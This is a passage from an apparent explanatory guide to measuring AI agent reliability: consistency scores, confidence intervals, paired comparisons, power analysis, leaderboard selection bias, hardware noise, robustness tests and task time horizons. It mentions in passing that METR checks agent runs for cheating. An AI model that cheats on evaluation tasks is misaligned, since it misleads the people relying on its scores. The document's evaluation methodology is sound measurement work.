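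For each of those 8,092 pairs, the researchers found the first step at which the two runs acted differently:

| First difference between the two runs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Searching (number, type or content of searches) | 43.9% |
| Writing the answer, after the same steps | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| One run took extra steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tool or document collection | 5.9% |
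| Other | 3.0% |

The most common difference, accounting for 20.1% of the pairs, was how many searches the system launched at once in its first round. For example, when asked about the administrative reports in one product, it launched four searches in one run and three in another.

The designers could fix the number of searches for a given question, and Gupta and colleagues suggest trying such rules. But the first difference isn't necessarily the one that changed the answer, and nobody has yet tested whether such a rule would help. The rule would not fix the 185 pairs in which the system took the same steps and then stated contradictory facts.

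### Scores for outcomes, steps and costs

pass@k and pass^k measure success. Rabanser and colleagues wanted scores for consistency that would be separate from success, and they defined one for outcomes, two for trajectories and one for resources. All of them run from 0 to 1.

*Outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where *p* is the agent's observed success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes exactly half the runs. With five runs, a single run that disagrees with the other four lowers the task's score from 1 to 0.36, and two that disagree with the other three lower it to 0.04.

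*Trajectory consistency* has two parts. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of proportions and is 0 when they are identical. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1.

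Suppose one run looks up a customer, looks up a flight, books it and sends a message, while another does the same but looks up the flight before the customer. The types of action match perfectly, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other requires substituting two of the four actions, so the second score is 0.5. The order sometimes matters a lot. If a shopping agent charges the card before it checks the stock, and something interrupts it in between, the customer has paid for an item that may be out of stock.

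*Resource consistency* measures how much an agent's use of money, time, tool calls and similar resources varies between runs. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the average. The score is e^(−m), where m is the mean of these ratios. If the mean ratio is 0.5, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

The paper and Princeton's *Methodology* page define these scores differently, so anyone reproducing them should check which version they are using. The web page's formula takes the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lowers the score, while the paper's does not. The paper describes resource consistency as covering only successful runs, but the web page includes failed runs too. The overall consistency score weights outcomes, trajectories and resources equally.

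### The mistake in the first formula

The preprint of the Princeton study used a different formula for outcome consistency, which gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, whether the agent passed two runs out of five or four. The formula was 1 − s²/(p(1 − p)), where s² is the sample variance of the passes and failures. The sample variance uses a divisor of *m* − 1 instead of *m*, so it is *m*/(*m* − 1) times as large as p(1 − p). With five runs, the fraction is always 1.25 and the formula always gives −0.25, which the software raised to zero.

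The old score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. For example, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page lists an outcome consistency of 0.538 on the 26 clean airline tasks, or 14 of 26. The group's *Benchmark* pages, where the average was 0.52 for both the full and the clean airline tasks, cover the same number of agents and probably use the old formula too.

Four readers independently reported the mistake, and the Princeton researchers corrected it in the final version. The researchers say they should have used the variance of the observed runs, p(1 − p), instead of the sample variance. The corrected formula also changes the denominator from p(1 − p) to ¼, the largest variance a pass-or-fail task can have. Without this second change, the formula would divide p(1 − p) by itself and still give zero for every mixed task. The corrected formula is 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals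 (2p − 1)².

The same runs score either the same or higher under the new formula. In the newsletter that announced the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Scores on the current tracker range from 0.55 to 0.87, but the higher numbers don't mean that agents have become more consistent.

### Testing the corrected formula

Outcome consistency is useful only alongside the success rate, because an agent that fails every task every time scores 1. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker, with an accuracy of 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. Some agents in the Princeton study became more consistent on harder GAIA questions, probably because they failed them every time.

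The formula also gives the same score whether repeated failures are alike or different. New York City's chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. Ten failures out of ten would have given it a perfect score for outcome consistency, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a low score would have exposed its problems. To detect such differences, a tester has to compare the answers themselves. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, measures how often all runs reach the same verdict on a case. It splits that agreement into cases where the shared verdict is right, which is pass^k, and cases where it is wrong.

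The score is also too high on average when there are few runs. An agent that passes each run with probability ½ should score 0, because its results are as inconsistent as possible. But in five runs it will sometimes pass four or five by luck, and its average score is 0.2. In general, the expected excess for a task is 4p(1 − p)/m, where *p* is now the true success probability. The excess shrinks as the number of runs grows, so scores from five runs and from twenty aren't directly comparable.

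Replacing *S*, the average score over all tasks, with (mS − 1)/(m − 1) removes this excess. For the tracker, where *m* is 5, this lowers the best outcome consistency from 0.87 to about 0.84 and the worst from 0.55 to about 0.44. The adjusted scores mean that two runs of the same task would end the same way about 92% of the time for the best agent and 72% for the worst, compared with 50% for coin flips.

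### How the Princeton agents compare

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They also found that newer models weren't reliably more consistent on both benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. Consistency was generally higher on τ-bench, where an agent has a small set of tools, than on GAIA, where it searches the open web. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

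The agents repeated the same types of action more consistently (scores of 0.77 to 0.90) than the order of those actions (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and take it as a sign of unstable planning. The evidence for that is weak. Swapping two steps lowers only the score for order, so any agent that sometimes varies the order of independent steps, such as looking up a customer and a flight, will have a gap even though the order doesn't matter.

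Resource consistency ranged from 0.68 to 0.81. A score of 0.74 means costs for the same task typically varied by about 30% of their average.

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, although larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer. They suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more between runs. The tracker shows that less accurate agents can also be more consistent. Two agents with success rates of 27.6% and 44.2% have an overall consistency of 0.76, while GPT-5.5, with a success rate of 71.1%, has 0.72.

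However, the two weaker agents have slightly less consistent outcomes than GPT-5.5 (0.69 and 0.68 against 0.71), so their advantage comes entirely from steps and costs. According to the *Methodology* page, the trajectory scores compare only successful runs. A weak agent succeeds mostly on easy tasks, which may have few sensible routes. A fair comparison would use only the tasks that both agents solved. The finding shows that a more capable model isn't automatically more consistent, but without that comparison it is a poor reason to choose a smaller one.

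### When variation is useful

The objection that consistency isn't always desirable applies beyond brainstorming. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that would stop one with a fixed routine, or find a quicker solution. Training an agent to behave the same way every time could also discourage it from exploring, which is how it learns new strategies. The KTH results give the objection some support. DeepSWE lost a third of its successes at temperature zero, and retries raised its score from 34.4% to 52.9% only because its attempts differed.

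Rabanser and colleagues reply that a consistency score describes an agent's behaviour, and that whether a high score is good depends on the use. A company that values flexibility can leave trajectory consistency out of its overall score and use it only to diagnose problems. This is reasonable, but the overall score is then less useful for ranking agents, because the order may change with the weights each company chooses.

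The objection is much stronger when applied to an agent's steps than to its outcomes. If success for a brainstorming tool means offering ten usable ideas, the tool can suggest different ideas every time and still succeed in every run. Variation in whether runs succeed helps mainly in the uses that suit pass@k.

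## Working out the uncertainty and comparing two agents

An agent that passes 80% of its runs might have scored 75% or 85% on another day or with other tasks. A *confidence interval* is a range around the score that accounts for this chance variation. Its width depends on whether the tester wants to know how well the agent does on these particular tasks or how well it would do on tasks like them.

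NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a February 2026 report by the US standards agency, calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is often enough for a developer checking whether a change broke anything. An airline choosing an agent needs generalized accuracy, because its customers will make requests that aren't among the 26 in the test. Two agents can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference in generalized accuracy.

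### Two sources of chance error

Suppose a tester runs each of *N* tasks *K* times (*K* is written as *m* in the pass@k formulas). The average score is affected by chance variation between runs of the same task and by which tasks were chosen. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a 2025 paper, calls the first prediction noise and the second data noise.

If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). This is 0 for a task the agent always passes or always fails, and 0.25 for a task it passes half the time. The *within-task variance* is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks. The *between-task variance* measures how much *p* differs between tasks.

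Averaging *K* runs of a task divides the within-task variance by *K* but leaves the between-task variance as it was. Averaging over *N* independent tasks then divides the total by *N*. For generalized accuracy, this gives:

variance of the score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / N

For benchmark accuracy the tasks never change, so differences between them add no chance error:

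variance of the score = within-task variance / (N × K)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true success rate.

The coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected show how much the two standard errors can differ. Devstral-2 with the minimal scaffold averaged 63.5% over ten runs of 500 tasks, and the standard deviation of the ten scores was 1.1 percentage points. Squaring 0.011 and multiplying by 500 gives a within-task variance of about 0.06. For pass-or-fail results, the two variances always sum to the average success rate times the average failure rate, here 0.635 × 0.365 ≈ 0.23. The between-task variance is therefore about 0.17.

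| Runs per task | Standard error for these 500 tasks | Standard error for tasks like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 points | 2.15 points |
| 5 | 0.49 points | 1.92 points |
| 10 | 0.35 points | 1.88 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.85 points |

With one run per task, the 95% interval is about ±2.2 points for the same bug reports and ±4.2 for new ones. Ten runs per task narrow it to ±0.7 for the same reports but only to ±3.7 for new ones. A tester needs more tasks to get well below ±3.7.

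On a small benchmark the choice of tasks matters far more. After one run, an agent with an 80% success rate on 26 tasks, as in the clean airline set, would have a standard error for new tasks of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 26), or about 7.8 points, giving an interval from roughly 65% to 95%. If the two variances are in the same proportion as Devstral-2's, five runs would reduce the standard error only to about 7.0 points.

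To get the standard error for new tasks, a tester can average the runs of each task, take the standard deviation of those *N* averages and divide by √N, without separating the variances. The common mistake is to treat all the runs as independent observations. For Devstral-2's 5,000 runs, that gives a standard error of 0.68 points, when the correct figure is 0.35 for the same tasks and 1.88 for new ones. None of these calculations accounts for grading mistakes.

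Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the error. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. This replaces random variation between runs with a difference between questions, which extra runs cannot average away.

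### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the between-task variance divided by the sum of the two variances. It is 1 if each task gives the same result on every run and 0 if all tasks have the same chance of success. For Devstral-2 it is 0.17/0.23, or about 0.74.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the intraclass correlation (ICC) alongside accuracy. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions. The last column of the table is calculated from the variances and ICCs they report.

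| GAIA level | Model | Success rate | ICC | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |

GPT-5's results on a given level 3 question varied more than GPT-4o's, as the last column shows. Its ICC was twice as high because GPT-4o failed almost everything, which left little difference between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues take this doubling as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent, and they argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. But an agent with a 95% chance of success on every task has an ICC of 0, even though most companies would be satisfied with that success rate. Within-task variance is a more direct measure of consistency,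 and the corrected Princeton score for outcomes is 1 minus four times that variance.

The ICC is more useful for planning a test. *K* runs on each of *N* tasks estimate generalized accuracy about as precisely as NK / (1 + (K − 1) × ICC) runs on separate tasks. By this formula, Devstral-2's 5,000 runs are equivalent to about 650 on separate tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore advise testers to use every available task before adding runs per task. In their example of a 400-run budget, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. When few tasks are available, the estimate can remain imprecise even after many runs. In their level 3 results, GPT-5 made 1,664 attempts at 26 questions, and the 95% interval for its success rate still extended from 28.1% to 60.4%.

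They also advise 8 to 16 runs per task for simpler tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, because their ICC estimates kept falling up to those numbers of runs. For GPT-4o on level 1, the estimate fell from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64. Most of that fall comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the task averages as the between-task variance, even though those averages still include some random variation from individual runs. Subtracting the within-task variance divided by *K* corrects for this, and the level 1 estimate is then about 0.57 with two runs and 0.56 with 64. On level 3, the corrected estimate is about 0.27 with four runs and 0.30 with 64. A few runs may therefore be enough to estimate the ICC if the tester makes this correction.

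### Tasks that share a source

Tasks can resemble one another too, for example when several questions concern the same passage or several bugs come from the same project. If an agent misreads the passage, it is likely to miss all the questions on it. The formulas above treat each of those failures as independent evidence, so they make the interval too narrow.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*. For every pair of tasks from the same source, the tester multiplies one task's distance from the average score by the other's. The tester then divides the sum of these products by N² and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If tasks from the same source tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to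 1.34 points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems from a collection in which each template has many variants. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The usual 95% intervals didn't widen to match, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

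A standard formula from survey research predicts that the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (v − 1)ρ, where *v* is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the intraclass correlation between tasks from one source. Even a small ρ matters when each source has many tasks. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and Qiu found that a typical agent's ρ was only 0.034. If the tasks were spread evenly over the projects, the factor would be about 2.4, and Devstral-2's standard error with one run would rise from 2.15 to about 3.3 points. The larger figure applies to bugs from new projects, so a company that cares only about new bugs in the same 12 projects can use the smaller one.

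With very few sources, a tester can't correct the interval using only the test's own data. Qiu tried resampling whole projects, and the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Taking ρ from earlier agents' results on the same benchmark worked better. τ-bench's airline tasks are an extreme case because they all share one policy and one database. The results can't show how much an agent's success rate would change at another airline, however many of the tasks it passes.

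### The dispute over small benchmarks

Miller's formulas rely on the *central limit theorem*, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks are often too small for this approximation. For example, if an agent passes all 26 tasks in a single run, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

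In simulated benchmarks with 100 tasks and true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller benchmarks. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

For a single agent with one result per task, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements for the central limit theorem interval. The *Wilson interval* uses an adjusted formula that always stays between 0 and 100%. For 21 passes out of 26, the central limit theorem gives 66% to 96% and the Wilson formula gives 62% to 92%. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. After *S* passes in *N* tasks, the true rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval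 is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 26 passes out of 26, it runs from about 87% to 99.9%.

A common objection to Bayesian methods is that the answer depends on the starting assumption. Bowyer and colleagues reply that their starting assumption favours no particular success rate. They also simulated agents that were mostly very good or mostly very bad, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. The other common objection is the cost of the computation, which matters little here because running the agents costs far more.

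The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. Miller specifies a large number of questions and suggests new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The drop from 95% to 92.5% is small compared with the effect of treating repeated runs as independent. In the Devstral-2 example, that mistake would produce "95%" intervals that contain the true rate for new tasks only about half the time. But many agent benchmarks have 26, 50 or 100 tasks, and the better intervals take only a line or two of code, so there is little reason not to use them.

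With several runs per task, neither simple replacement applies directly. Bowyer and colleagues' model for clustered questions fits if we treat each task as a cluster and each run as a question in it. In their simulations of clustered data, it was the only method whose intervals were accurate at every benchmark size. However, the simulated data came from the same model the method assumes, which gave it an advantage.

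NIST recommends considering another approach, the *generalized linear mixed model*. It uses the results of many language models together to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. NIST applied it to 22 models on three question-answering benchmarks. The accuracy estimates were similar to plain averages, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower. The method requires more assumptions, though some of them can be checked. It can also separate the two kinds of variance. The models averaged about 83% both on a set of word problems about tables and on a set of logic questions, but their answers to the same question varied more between attempts on the logic set. None of the three benchmarks tests agents that act over many steps.

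### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the tester should compare their scores task by task. A task's difficulty moves both scores in the same direction, so taking the difference removes much of the random variation that comes from the choice of tasks.

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once. A passes 70 and B passes 62. They have 56 passes in common, A alone passes another 14, B alone passes another 6, and both fail the remaining 24.

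A tester who ignored the pairing would combine the two standard errors as √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 100), which is about 6.7 points. To use the pairing, the tester scores each task as +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise. These 100 differences average 0.08 and have a variance of about 0.196, so the standard error is √(0.196 / 100), or about 4.4 points. Without the pairing, the tester would need more than twice as many tasks to get the same precision.

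The 95% interval for A's lead is 8 ± 8.7 points, or −0.7 to +16.7. It includes zero, so the result is inconclusive. McNemar's exact test, which uses only the 20 tasks on which the agents differed, is also inconclusive. If neither agent were better, A and B would be equally likely to win each of those tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time.

The tester now runs every task five times with each agent. Suppose A still leads by 8 points, and each agent has a within-task variance of 0.06, the same as Devstral-2. In the single-run test, chance variation between runs accounted for 0.12 of the total variance of 0.196. The other 0.076 came from real differences in which tasks suit which agent. Five runs cut the 0.12 to 0.024, so the total is 0.10 and the standard error is 3.2 points. The interval is now 1.8 to 14.2 points. The tester can conclude that A is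 better on tasks of this kind, but the lead could be two points or ten, so a buyer who would pay extra only for the larger lead still can't decide.

Scores such as pass^k have no equally simple formula, but a *bootstrap over tasks* can handle them:

1. Calculate each agent's score on each task from all its runs.
2. Draw *N* tasks at random from the *N* in the benchmark, allowing repeats, and keep both agents' scores for each task drawn.
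3. Calculate the difference between the agents' averages.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

When using the bootstrap, the tester has to resample whole tasks because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office assistants, does this because a pilot study found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.48. Bowyer and colleagues' warning about using the bootstrap on small benchmarks still applies.

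Comparing an agent with itself is also useful. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), researchers ran an unchanged agent twice on τ²-bench's shop tasks, three days apart. The difference in success was 0.00 points, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −6.98 to +7.27. They therefore treated differences of a few points on those tasks as ordinary variation.

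When several agents have similar scores, it makes sense to report groups instead of exact ranks. *SimuVerity* (2026) ran six agents three times on 101 engineering tasks and used paired comparisons to sort them into four tiers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 shared the top tier, and their order changed between runs.

### How large a difference a test can detect

A *power analysis*, done before the main runs, shows whether a test is large enough to be useful. The tester chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and usually aims for an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Miller's formula for the number of tasks is then:

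N = 7.85 × (ω² + within-task variance of A / K + within-task variance of B / K) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across tasks of A's true advantage over B. This variance was 0.076 in the example above. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

With the variances from the example and five runs per task, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 870 tasks. A test with 100 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, and one with 26 tasks only differences of about 17 or more. The 26 clean airline tasks can therefore show large gaps between agents but are not suitable for ranking close competitors.

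More runs help most when the main problem is that results vary between runs of the same task. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs needed instead. At the median run-to-run deviation in their experiments, 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures apply only to benchmark accuracy on the same 500 tasks. For generalized accuracy, if ω² were 0.076, a 500-task test could not reliably detect differences below about 3.4 points, however many runs it used. Two versions of the same agent usually succeed on much the same tasks, so their ω² is smaller and a test can detect smaller differences between them.

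### Reporting the best result

A valid interval for one run becomes misleading if the tester picked that run for its high score. Devstral-2's best score in the ten runs, for example, was 65.0%, 1.5 points above its average.

Developers can also select among versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could test several private versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best score. In a simulation, a company whose models were weaker on average could overtake a stronger rival this way. The more versions a company tests, the more its published score is likely to be due to luck.

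The top score on a leaderboard tends to overstate the winner's ability, even if everyone reports every result, because the winner is usually both good and lucky. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated its size in *SOTA or Luck?*, using SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries had attempted the same 500 tasks. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of those tasks, ranked the entries again and measured how much higher each winner scored on the sample than on the full set. They then scaled this difference down to match a benchmark of 500 tasks.

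The two leaders had tied at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that this overstates their generalized accuracy by 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The test couldn't reliably rank the 13 entries in the leading group. To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked the winner on half the tasks of each of several benchmarks and scored it again on the other half. The adjustment cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

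Choosing among comparisons can also make chance differences look real. Six agents make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, a 5% significance threshold would produce 0.75 false differences on average. A tester can limit these errors by naming the main comparison in advance or using a stricter threshold for the rest. Reports should also give the number of runs and versions tried, including unpublished ones.

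### Differences caused by hardware

Computing resources can consistently raise or lower an agent's score, so repeating the test on the same machines won't reveal their effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents carry out technical tasks on a computer. The company ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

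The strictest setup gave each task exactly the processing power and memory that the benchmark specified, and shut down any task that exceeded them, even briefly. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. Tripling the resources cut this to 2.1%, but success rates barely changed, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway.

Beyond three times the specification, success rose faster than errors fell because the agents could now use methods that needed more memory. In one statistics task, some models first installed a large set of data-analysis tools. Under tight limits, this used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory. The ranking of two models could therefore reverse depending on the machine's limits, even though both sets of limits are reasonable.

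The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised success by 1.54 points in a test of 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on the model's servers, but didn't measure the variation. It advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the agents ran under documented and matching conditions. That threshold comes mainly from one benchmark, and a tester can avoid relying on it by running both agents on the same machines, alternating between them over several days.

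Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets its limits using Anthropic's method. The developers first ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, and leading models rarely run out of time. The update also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that all the latest models had solved five times out of five. Removing tasks that every agent passes lowers all the scores, so results from versions 3.0 and 4.0 aren't comparable. Testers now have to run the agents again when the first digit of the version number changes, but only regrade the existing runs when the second changes. Old results stay valid when the third changes.

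## Changing the wording, the tools and the length of tasks

In the tests described so far, the agent received the same instruction, tools and data on every run. In real use, customers phrase the same request differently, servers time out, and a software update can rename a field in the database. Testers measure robustness by making such changes on purpose and checking how far the success rate falls.

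### How to build the three tests

Rabanser and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions, whether the tools worked, and the format of the tools and their data.

For the wording test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task's instruction. For example, "cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan". The starting state and the success rule stayed the same.

For the fault test, a tester can put a small program between the scaffold and the tools. The program passes on each tool call or, with a set probability, returns an error such as a timeout, a refused login or a garbled reply. The Princeton researchers set this probability at 20%. A robust agent tries again or finds another way to get the information instead of abandoning the task.

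For the format test, a similar program changes the tools' interface. It can reorder the fields in a reply, write dates differently, or rename a parameter from "reservation_id" to "bookingRef". The Princeton researchers varied naming conventions and the formats of data and replies, at what they call medium intensity.

A careless format change can make the task unsolvable. The date 05/12/2026 means 5 December in London and May 12 in New York, so the tool's description has to say whether the day or the month comes first. The program that checks the final database must also read the new format, or it will mark correct runs as failures. If the tester renames a tool, they also have to change the name wherever the company's policy mentions it.

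For each kind of change, the score is:

robustness = success rate under the change / ordinary success rate, capped at 1

An agent that falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9. The cap keeps the score between 0 and 1, like the other Princeton measures, and the overall robustness score is the average of the three.

### Problems with the ratio

A paraphrase can change the meaning of a task. Suppose a customer with an unchangeable basic economy ticket asks to "move my flight to Tuesday", and the paraphrase is "rebook me for Tuesday". An agent could reasonably read the second request as permission to cancel the ticket and book a new one, and then fail because the database is unchanged in the answer key. Similarly, if a paraphrase of a GAIA question dropped "round to the nearest thousand", an agent could fail by giving an unrounded answer.

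Bad paraphrases lower the scores of capable agents most, because an agent that already failed the task can't score lower on it. A person should therefore compare each paraphrase with the original. Any paraphrase that makes every agent fail a task they normally solve is also worth rechecking.

The cap biases the score downward. If the changes don't affect an agent with a 60% success rate, it will still, by chance, do slightly better under the changed conditions in some tests and slightly worse in others. The cap reduces every better result to 1 but leaves the worse ones as they are, so the average score falls below 1 by about 0.4 times the ratio's standard error.

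The standard error is about 0.05 with 26 tasks, five runs of each task under each condition, and a within-task variance of 0.06 (the figure for the coding model Devstral-2). This unaffected agent would then score 0.98 on average. With only one run of each task under each condition, it would score about 0.955. The average robustness on the clean airline tasks was 0.94, so chance may account for a good part of the 0.06 shortfall from 1.

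The same standard error makes it hard to compare agents. The difference between two agents' ratios would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.14, so ratios of 0.85 and 0.95 would not be enough to show that the agents differ. With GAIA's 165 questions, the margin would be about ±0.06 if the other figures stayed the same.

Dividing by the ordinary success rate also makes the same drop look larger when that rate is lower. An agent that falls from 80% to 74% scores 0.93, while one that falls from 20% to 14% scores 0.70, although each fails six more customers in every hundred. Rabanser and colleagues divide to separate reliability from capability, and they acknowledge that the choice is subjective. A company that wants to know how many extra failures to expect needs the difference in percentage points.

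Finally, the ratio reflects only the net change. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with the original wording and 60 with a paraphrase, but it now fails 12 tasks it had solved and solves 12 it had failed. Its robustness score is a perfect 1. If the within-task variance is 0.06, an agent repeating the tasks with the original wording would lose about six successes and gain about six, so the paraphrase roughly doubled the number of tasks that change result.

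A more informative report would give the uncapped difference in success rates, with an interval from a task-by-task comparison. It would also give the share of previously solved tasks that the agent fails after the change, next to the share it fails when rerun with nothing changed.

### Faults and formats did little harm

Most of the 15 agents in the Princeton study scored close to 1 for faults and formats. Scores for wording varied much more between agents, and the latest models were generally only modestly better than earlier ones. On GAIA, robustness was not systematically related to question difficulty.

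Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures but do worse when a request is rephrased. One likely reason is that a technical failure usually produces an error message, so the agent can try again, while a misunderstood instruction produces no error. Some of the difference may also come from paraphrases that changed the task, since random variation between runs would not by itself lower the average success rate.

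Retrying is very effective against brief, independent faults. Suppose a task needs ten tool calls and each call has a 20% chance of failing. An agent that never retries will get through all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), while one that tries each call up to five times will get through 99.7% of the time. Even if the chance of a fault rose to 50%, the second agent would still get through 73% of the time, and more often with more attempts per call. A near-perfect score on a test with such faults may therefore show little more than that the agent retries.

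Faults that retrying can't fix would be a harder test:

- A tool stays down for the rest of the task, so the agent has to find another route or tell the customer that it can't finish.
- A tool returns a plausible but outdated price, with no error message.
- A booking goes through, but the confirmation times out. An agent that simply tries again books the customer twice.

In the last case, the same habit that earns a high score on the ordinary fault test causes the harm. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their changes cover only some of those that agents meet in practice. They recommend benchmarks that can generate new variations and let testers rename fields or set the fault rate. They also recommend retesting agents regularly as their surroundings change. An airline could base its settings on its own records, for example by matching the length and frequency of its outages over the past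 year.

### Task length and the time horizon

Making a task longer changes the task, so there is no baseline to divide by. Testers instead use tasks of many lengths and estimate how success falls as length increases. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed summarising the result as a *time horizon*. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task at which it has an estimated 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it has an estimated 80% chance. The length of a task is the time a skilled person takes to do it.

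The researchers work at METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and explanations, sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that very long times affect less. For some tasks, METR has to rely on estimates instead.
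2. It runs the agent six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the agent's success at different task lengths, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The horizon is measured by how long people take to do a task, not how long the agent takes. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because the agent could do each one separately. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

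METR gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (the latter as cited from METR's GPT-5 report in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo, 2025). A company that needs four successes out of five should therefore plan around the 25-minute horizon.

### A constant chance of failure

The simplest model of long tasks assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If the failure rate is λ per minute of human task time, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

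P(success) = e^(−λt)

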